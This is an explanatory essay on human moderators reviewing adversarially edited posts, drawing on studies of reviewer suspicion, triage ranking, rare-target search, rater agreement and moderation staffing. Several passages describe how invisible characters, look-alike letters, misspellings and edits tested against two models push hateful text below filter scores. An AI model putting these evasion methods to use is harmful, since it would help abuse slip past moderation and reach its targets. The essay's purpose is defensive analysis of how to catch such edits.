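Readers suspected 86.8% of the edited reviews they found least clear, but only 25.5% of those they found very clear, which is close to the rate for originals. An edit that leaves a sentence easy to read may therefore attract little more suspicion than no edit. The paper also reports that readers were more suspicious when they saw no grammar errors. This may be a mistake, because the questionnaire asked whether each text respected the rules of grammar, while the paper seems to count "yes" as reporting an error.

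Some edits also changed how readers understood the review. Participants gave the expected label to 88.78% of the originals but only 71.86% of the edited versions. For two of the methods, the figure was 55.4%, little better than guessing. Edits like these would be little use to someone spreading abuse, because readers would no longer understand the message as intended.

The 60% figure probably overstates how often a moderator would notice such edits. The questionnaire explained what computer-altered text was and asked about it every time, and half of the reviews in the first part contained edits, while a moderator has to decide whether a post breaks the rules, and most posts in her queue are unedited. But she has more practice than most participants, which might help.

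Dyrmishi and colleagues left out single-character edits because they considered them easy to detect. Later studies, including *SinoGlyphBench* for Chinese characters, found that people can usually read altered words, but this does not show that they notice the changes. *What the Eyes See, the LLMs Miss* (2026), which includes a study of how well ordinary readers recognise altered insults, still describes the human side as underexplored. Reviewers cannot notice invisible characters by looking at the text because these do not appear on the screen.

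A moderator can remove a disguised threat without noticing that someone edited the text. Noticing the edit matters more when a platform wants to find such edits, for example to repair its filter.

### Why suspicion is a poor way to find edits

Suppose a platform asks its reviewers to report every text that looks altered, and one text in 1,000 contains an edit. If p is the share of texts with edits, h the share of those that reviewers report, and f the share of unedited texts that they report by mistake, then the share of reports that are correct is

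p h / ( p h + (1 − p) f ).

If 1,000 texts in a million contained edits, reviewers with the detection and false positive rates in the 2023 study would report 603 of them, along with about 214,000 unedited texts. Only 0.28% of their reports would be correct.

The platform could tell reviewers to report a text only when they were quite sure. Signal detection theory, a standard model of such decisions, roughly predicts the effect. It assumes that readers' suspicion of unedited texts follows a bell curve, that their suspicion of edited texts follows the same curve shifted upward, and that each reader reports every text above a personal cut-off. The study's two percentages determine the size of the shift, and moving the cut-off gives the other rows.

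| Unedited texts reported | Edited texts reported | Reports that are correct |
|---|---|---|
| 21.43% | 60.33% | 0.28% |
| 5% | 28% | 0.55% |
| 1% | 10% | 1.0% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 2.0% |

Even if reviewers were so cautious that they reported only one in 1,000 unedited texts, about 98% of their reports would still be wrong, and they would miss nearly all the edited texts. Real reviewers won't follow the bell curves exactly, but the model shows that asking them to be more cautious doesn't solve the problem.

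### Reviewers read what the model ranks highly

A moderator can only act on posts that she opens. The chance that she catches an edited post is therefore

P(caught) = P(shown) × P(recognised, if shown).

Suppose the owner of the gardening forum has time to read the 30 highest-scoring posts out of 1,000 a day. An invitation to play chess that scores 0.96 will be among them. If a misspelling lowers its score to 0.20, perhaps 150 other posts will rank above it, and she will never open it, though she would recognise it at once. If she recognises 99% of the edited posts she reads but only 5% of them reach her, she catches about 5%. Recognising the remaining 1% would barely raise that figure, whereas doubling the share that reaches her would double it.

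*The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* covers 375 million tweets posted within 24 hours in September 2022. Trained native speakers labeled samples in eight languages. On average, 0.29% of tweets were hateful, and about half of those were among the 3.2% of tweets that a model scored as most hateful. The table estimates how many moderators would have to work each day, based on eight-hour shifts and the researchers' assumption that one moderator could review 100 tweets an hour.

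| Tweets to review | One reviewer per tweet | Three reviewers per tweet |
|---|---|---|
| All 375 million | 469,000 | 1,406,000 |
| Top half by score | 234,000 | 703,000 |
| Top 3.2% by score | 15,000 | 45,000 |

These numbers are only an illustration, based on one day in 2022 on a service that has since changed owners. The 375 million also include retweets, which don't need separate review. The study's other figures imply just under 100 million original tweets in the eight languages. Reviewing each of these once would take about 120,000 people, and reviewing only the top 3.2% would take about 4,000.

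The same figures show why operators have their reviewers start at the top of the ranking. Within the top 3.2%, about one tweet in 22 was hateful, compared with one in 670 among the rest. A reviewer who reads 800 tweets a shift would find about 36 hateful tweets in the first group and one in the second. An edit that lowers a hateful tweet's score can move the tweet into the second group, which reviewers have less reason to read. If the tweet landed in the middle of the ranking, reviewers would have to read half of all tweets to reach it.

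Platforms can also take account of how far a post is spreading. In their simulation, the researchers ranked each tweet by

S = h × log(1 + e),

where h is the hatefulness score and e is the number of likes, replies and other interactions in the first ten minutes. A tweet with a score of 0.9 and 20 interactions gets S = 0.9 × log 21 = 2.74. If an edit lowers the hatefulness score to 0.3, the tweet needs 21³ − 1 = 9,260 interactions to regain its place. Popularity can still bring an edited post to a reviewer's attention, but in this ranking it has to become very popular first.

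On some platforms, people don't review most moderation decisions. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the second half of 2025, and automated systems dealt with 93.8% of violating content without human review, according to its February 2026 transparency report, as covered in Social Media Today's *TikTok publishes latest EU usage, enforcement data*. If that share applies to all the removals, people handled about 7 million items, or 38,000 a day. TikTok also reports that 97.6% of the automated decisions proved correct, but that figure covers only decisions to act against content, so it excludes edited posts that the systems left online.

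### What the reviewer's screen leaves out

A review screen that shows a post exactly as members see it also hides anything they can't see. If someone has put an invisible character into a threat, the moderator sees an ordinary threat and removes it. Nothing on the screen explains why the filter gave such an obvious threat a low score. If she then searches for copies by typing the same words, a search that compares stored characters may miss every copy. The weakness in the filter remains, and the next altered threat reaches her only by chance.

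Edited search queries are harder to review because the effect appears in the retrieved documents. In the earlier example, a typo in a question about yellow tomato leaves replaced the page on magnesium with one on courgettes. A reviewer reading the search log would see only a slightly misspelled question. To discover the problem, she would also have to run the corrected question, compare the two lists of documents, and know enough about tomatoes to realise that the missing page mattered.

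Reviewers also see queries late. A retriever returns documents within moments, and the person who typed the query has read the answer long before anyone opens the log. A reviewer can help the operator fix the system, but can't take back a confidential document that someone has already read.

### Rare targets are easy to miss

Reviewers may also overlook some of the edited posts they do open. Psychologists have studied a similar problem in people who search images for something rare. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* cites several experiments, including one by Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, in which untrained people missed at least 40% of the targets when at most a tenth of the images contained one.

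Part of the explanation is that people become less ready to say they have found a target when targets are rare. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews studies that compared targets present in about 2% of images with targets present in about half. When targets were rare, people found a smaller share of them and raised fewer false alarms, which in the bell-curve model means they had raised their cut-off. They also looked at fewer objects in each image and decided more quickly that nothing was there.

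Lapses in attention also contribute to misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tracked how often 60 people's minds wandered while they searched for targets present in 10% or 50% of trials, and attributed most of the misses to mind wandering. Trained searchers miss rare targets too. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites evidence of this in radiologists and airport security staff, whose targets can be much rarer than those in most laboratory experiments. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* puts breast cancer at three or four cases per 1,000 women screened in North America.

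Moderators probably face a milder version of this problem. Even in the top 3.2% of tweets, only about 4.5% were hateful, a rate at which laboratory searchers start to miss targets, and edited hateful tweets would be rarer still. But an insult in a 20-word post is much harder to overlook than a tumour in a breast scan. The two tasks are more alike when a moderator has to find one bad sentence in a long post or one odd letter in a word. The rarity of edited posts is another reason to expect moderators to notice fewer edits than the participants in the 2023 study, where half of the reviews contained one.

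### When reviewers disagree

Two reviewers who read the same post carefully may still reach different verdicts. In the Twitter study, three native speakers labelled each tweet as hateful, merely offensive or neutral. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.50. If A is the share of cases on which reviewers agree and C the share on which they would agree by chance, kappa is

κ = (A − C) / (1 − C).

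If two reviewers would agree on 60% of tweets by chance, a kappa of 0.50 means they actually agree on 80%. Kappa ranged from 0.36 for Spanish to 0.65 for Turkish.

Volunteer moderators disagree too. *Venire* (Koshy, Choi and colleagues, 2024) cites two earlier studies of large Reddit discussion groups, in which moderators disagreed on 23% of comments in one and 13% in the other (the paper's introduction gives 16%).

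An edit can leave a reviewer unsure what a word is, as well as whether the post breaks the rules. Having several people vote helps. If each reviewer is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong only 10.4% of the time. But using three reviewers triples the work, and their errors aren't independent when they all fail to recognise the same disguised word.

Some disguised text is clear only to its intended readers. In *LLM-C3MOD*, Park, Jeong and colleagues (2025) asked two graduate students from Indonesia and Germany to judge 16 Korean comments in English translation. Each got nine right. Neither could judge a comment about *Gag Concert*, a Korean comedy show that people mention online when real events seem more absurd than its sketches. In a second small test, cultural background notes raised the accuracy of three outsiders from 22% to 61% on 12 comments.

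These comments weren't edited, but edited ones would probably cause outsiders more trouble. A Korean reader may recognise a misspelled insult by its sound, but a reviewer who depends on machine translation can't. The translation may turn the insult into an innocent word or leave it out.

### Would more reviewers solve the problem?

The Twitter researchers conclude that platforms miss most hate speech because of how they spend their money, not because of technical limits. About 80% of the hateful tweets were still online five months after posting. Tweets that all three annotators had called hateful were removed no more often (20.4%) than tweets that only one had (21.3%). Violent tweets were not removed more often than others either, and several open calls for mass violence were still online.

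Such tweets got past Twitter without any disguise. The researchers also searched the day's tweets for nine phrases calling for the murder of whole groups, and found 90 matches that had been online for about ten minutes. Only five were genuine calls for violence, so using a word list to remove tweets would have meant 17 wrong removals for each correct one. But those five used plain spelling, and a person could have judged all 90 matches in an hour.

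The simulation supports the argument about resources. With the number of moderators the company reported to the EU in October 2023, human review of the highest-ranked tweets would have prevented only 24.5% of engagement with hateful tweets, averaged over six languages. Preventing 80% would have cost 7.9% of the company's annual revenue, or about $400 million, for all eight languages, and 1.3% for English alone. For comparison, the UK's Online Safety Act allows fines of up to 10% of global revenue. The researchers consider their estimates high because they assumed that three people would review every tweet. But they also assumed that reviewers would remove every hateful tweet they saw, and soon enough to stop it spreading.

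This argument is strong for ordinary hate speech, and it suggests that edits explain only a small part of what platforms miss. It is weaker for edited posts, because the costs depend on the model ranking hateful tweets near the top, and a successful edit prevents that. Extra staff would have to read further down the list, where each would find about one hateful tweet per shift, and only some of those would contain edits.

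An operator worried about edits may therefore do better to spend the money on restoring the ranking of edited posts in the review queue. Removing invisible characters or correcting a misspelling can bring a post back to the top, where the existing reviewers will read it. The repair only has to raise the post's score enough for reviewers to reach it, even if the score stays too low for the filter to block the post automatically.

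The operator could also send every widely shared post to a reviewer, whatever its score. In the Twitter sample, two thirds of the hateful tweets had no likes, replies or shares in the first ten minutes, while the 11% with the most engagement accounted for 80% of all engagement. This approach would miss most edited posts, but it would catch many of those about to reach large numbers of people. It would not help with private messages or search queries.

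### Auditing what the filter released

A random audit of the posts a filter released measures what the filter misses. It also bypasses triage, so an edit that lowers a post's score can't keep the post out of the sample. But an audit removes very few of the missed posts.

At the rates in the Twitter study, 10,000 tweets from outside the top 3.2% would include about 15 hateful ones, though chance could put the number anywhere from 8 to 23. Reading all 10,000 would take one person about 12 shifts. If one in 20 of the hateful tweets contained an edit, finding ten edited examples would mean reading about 133,000 tweets, which would take one person about 167 shifts.

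The operator can find examples faster by sampling suspicious-looking posts more heavily. Suppose a filter has released a million posts, and 20,000 of them contain mixed alphabets or invisible characters. Reviewers read 5,000 posts from this group and 5,000 from the other 980,000, and find ten edited attacks in the first sample and two in the second. Each attack found represents 4 in the first group and 196 in the second, so the estimated total is 40 + 392 = 432. This estimate is very uncertain because most of it comes from two posts. The operator can still use the ten examples from the first group to repair the filter, but looking only for odd characters would probably miss most of the attacks.

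Auditors are especially likely to miss rare targets because nearly everything they read is harmless. To guard against this, the Twitter researchers hid four known violations in every batch of 2,500 tweets and sent the whole batch back if the annotator failed to identify them. An operator could do the same with edited examples and also measure how often reviewers overlook them.

The evidence on whether such measures make people more alert is mixed. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes how Wolfe and colleagues tried seven ways to reduce misses, including having two people search together and forcing searchers to slow down. The only one that worked was inserting short bursts in which targets were common and searchers learned whether they were right, but it also increased false alarms. Researchers are still studying why feedback matters, and *The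 role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combines the results of many experiments on it. A short practice round with feedback at the start of each shift would be easy for moderators to try.

### Showing the stored characters

A review screen could show what the filter received as well as what members see. It might mark letters from a second alphabet in colour, display invisible characters as small boxes, and print the repaired text underneath. These marks would be exact, because a program can tell with certainty whether a word contains a Cyrillic letter, but they wouldn't show whether anyone meant harm. Persian spelling and many emoji need invisible characters, so the screen should leave those uses unmarked.

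Some evidence suggests that marking text helps reviewers. Thomas, Kelley and colleagues (2024), in *Supporting Human Raters with the Detection of Harmful Content*, tested a tool at Google in which a language model highlighted the words it classified as breaking a rule. Over two weeks, the reviewers' recall rose by 9 percentage points and their precision by 11, with no significant change in the time they took. The researchers compared these results with the same reviewers' work from the previous two weeks, and the reviewers had volunteered, so other changes may have contributed.

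That tool could make reviewers worse at catching edited text. If an edit causes the model to misclassify a post, the tool may highlight nothing, and the reviewer may conclude that the post is harmless. The researchers warn that such help could bias people toward agreeing with the model. Marking hidden characters avoids this problem because the marks don't depend on the model's output.

A better display doesn't help with posts that no reviewer opens, so the same program could also add posts to the review queue, for instance when an English word has an invisible character in the middle. Operators would need to check how many harmless posts this adds, especially from people who write in more than one language.

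### Reports from users

Users who report a post have read it themselves, so most edits make no difference to them. Their reports can bring a post to a moderator no matter how low the filter scored it. User reports are a small part of TikTok's system. Social Media Today's *TikTok publishes first transparency report on EU hate speech removal* counts 56,549 reports of illegal hate speech in the second half of 2025, covering about 30,128 separate items. TikTok says it removed 96.3% of the content it took down for breaking its rules before any user reported it. That figure leaves out everything that stayed online, so it doesn't show what share of all violations TikTok's systems find.

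User reports depend on somebody objecting to the text. The target of a disguised insult may well report it, but members of a group who enjoy a disguised joke about outsiders probably won't. Normally only the user sees a search query or chatbot conversation, so no bystander can report it.

Most reports are also wrong. In the Google review queue that Thomas and colleagues studied, reviewers found no violation in about 90% of them. The researchers tested a language model that could remove 41.5% of the reports from the queue and still pass on 95.1% of the real violations. That would save a lot of work, but an edit that gets text past the platform's filter may also cause this model to discard the report, so that no person sees it. An operator could avoid this by giving the model a repaired copy of the text, or by sending reports that several people have made independently straight to reviewers.

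Even when a person reviews a report, platforms don't always act on it. *Plattformen schludern bei Hassrede und Accountsperren*, an article from the German news site netzpolitik.org, covers a 2026 report by Appeals Centre Europe, an independent body that settles disputes between users and platforms. The centre examined cases where a platform had left reported hate speech online, and in 70% of them it thought the platform should have removed the content. People tend to appeal when they think they have a good case, so the error rate for all reports is probably lower.

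### Sending disagreements to people

An operator can run two or more models on every post and send a reviewer any post on which the models disagree. *DecisionRobust* showed in tests that an edit made for one model often fails on another, so this could work well for edited text. If a second model catches 80% of the edited posts that get past the first, those posts reach a reviewer. Someone who can test edits against both models would get more than the other 20% past both.

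When people review only the comments on which a model's verdicts differ, they can miss errors that the model makes consistently. Park and colleagues had GPT-4o judge 171 Korean comments three times each. The three verdicts were unanimous for 143 comments, and people reviewed the other 28. This cut the human work by 83.6%, and the combined system was right 78% of the time, compared with 71% for GPT-4o alone. The unanimous verdict was wrong for 31 comments and the human majority was wrong for seven of the 28, so about four fifths of the system's errors were in comments that no person reviewed.

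Combining different models may not help. When the researchers combined GPT-4o with two models from other companies, the three agreed on 78% of the comments but were right on only 72% of those. All three were probably weak on Korean internet culture. A spelling missing from all the models' training data could easily mislead every model in a group.

To catch edits in particular, the operator could use one model to score each post twice, first as it arrived and again after a program had removed hidden characters, replaced look-alikes and corrected the spelling. If the chess invitation scored 0.20 before repair and 0.95 after, the difference would be a good reason to show it to a moderator. This needs only one extra run of the model and, unlike a second opinion, points directly to an edit. It fails when the repair fails, and it can't detect a rewording that uses ordinary words. A wrong correction,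 such as changing Mrs Rooke's surname to "rook", would send a harmless post to the moderator, who could release it in a few seconds.

Disagreements between a model and a reviewer are also worth rechecking. Thomas and colleagues compared a language model's verdicts with 80,000 decisions by Google's reviewers and found that 7.4% differed. They then reread 400 of the disputed comments and agreed with the reviewer in 48% of cases, agreed with the model in 42%, and couldn't decide in the rest. These shares are rough because the researchers weren't trained in the policies, but the model and the reviewers evidently each make mistakes that the other can catch.

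Panels of moderators can settle the harder cases. Koshy and colleagues trained a model to predict which posts a team would disagree about, so that only those needed several votes. On a large public collection of toxic comments, sending a third of the cases to a panel made decisions nearly as consistent as sending all of them. On a smaller set based on a real Reddit rule, similar consistency required sending 60%. The model works from the text of the post, so an edit might keep it from flagging a difficult case. An operator would still need to send a few posts to the panel at random.
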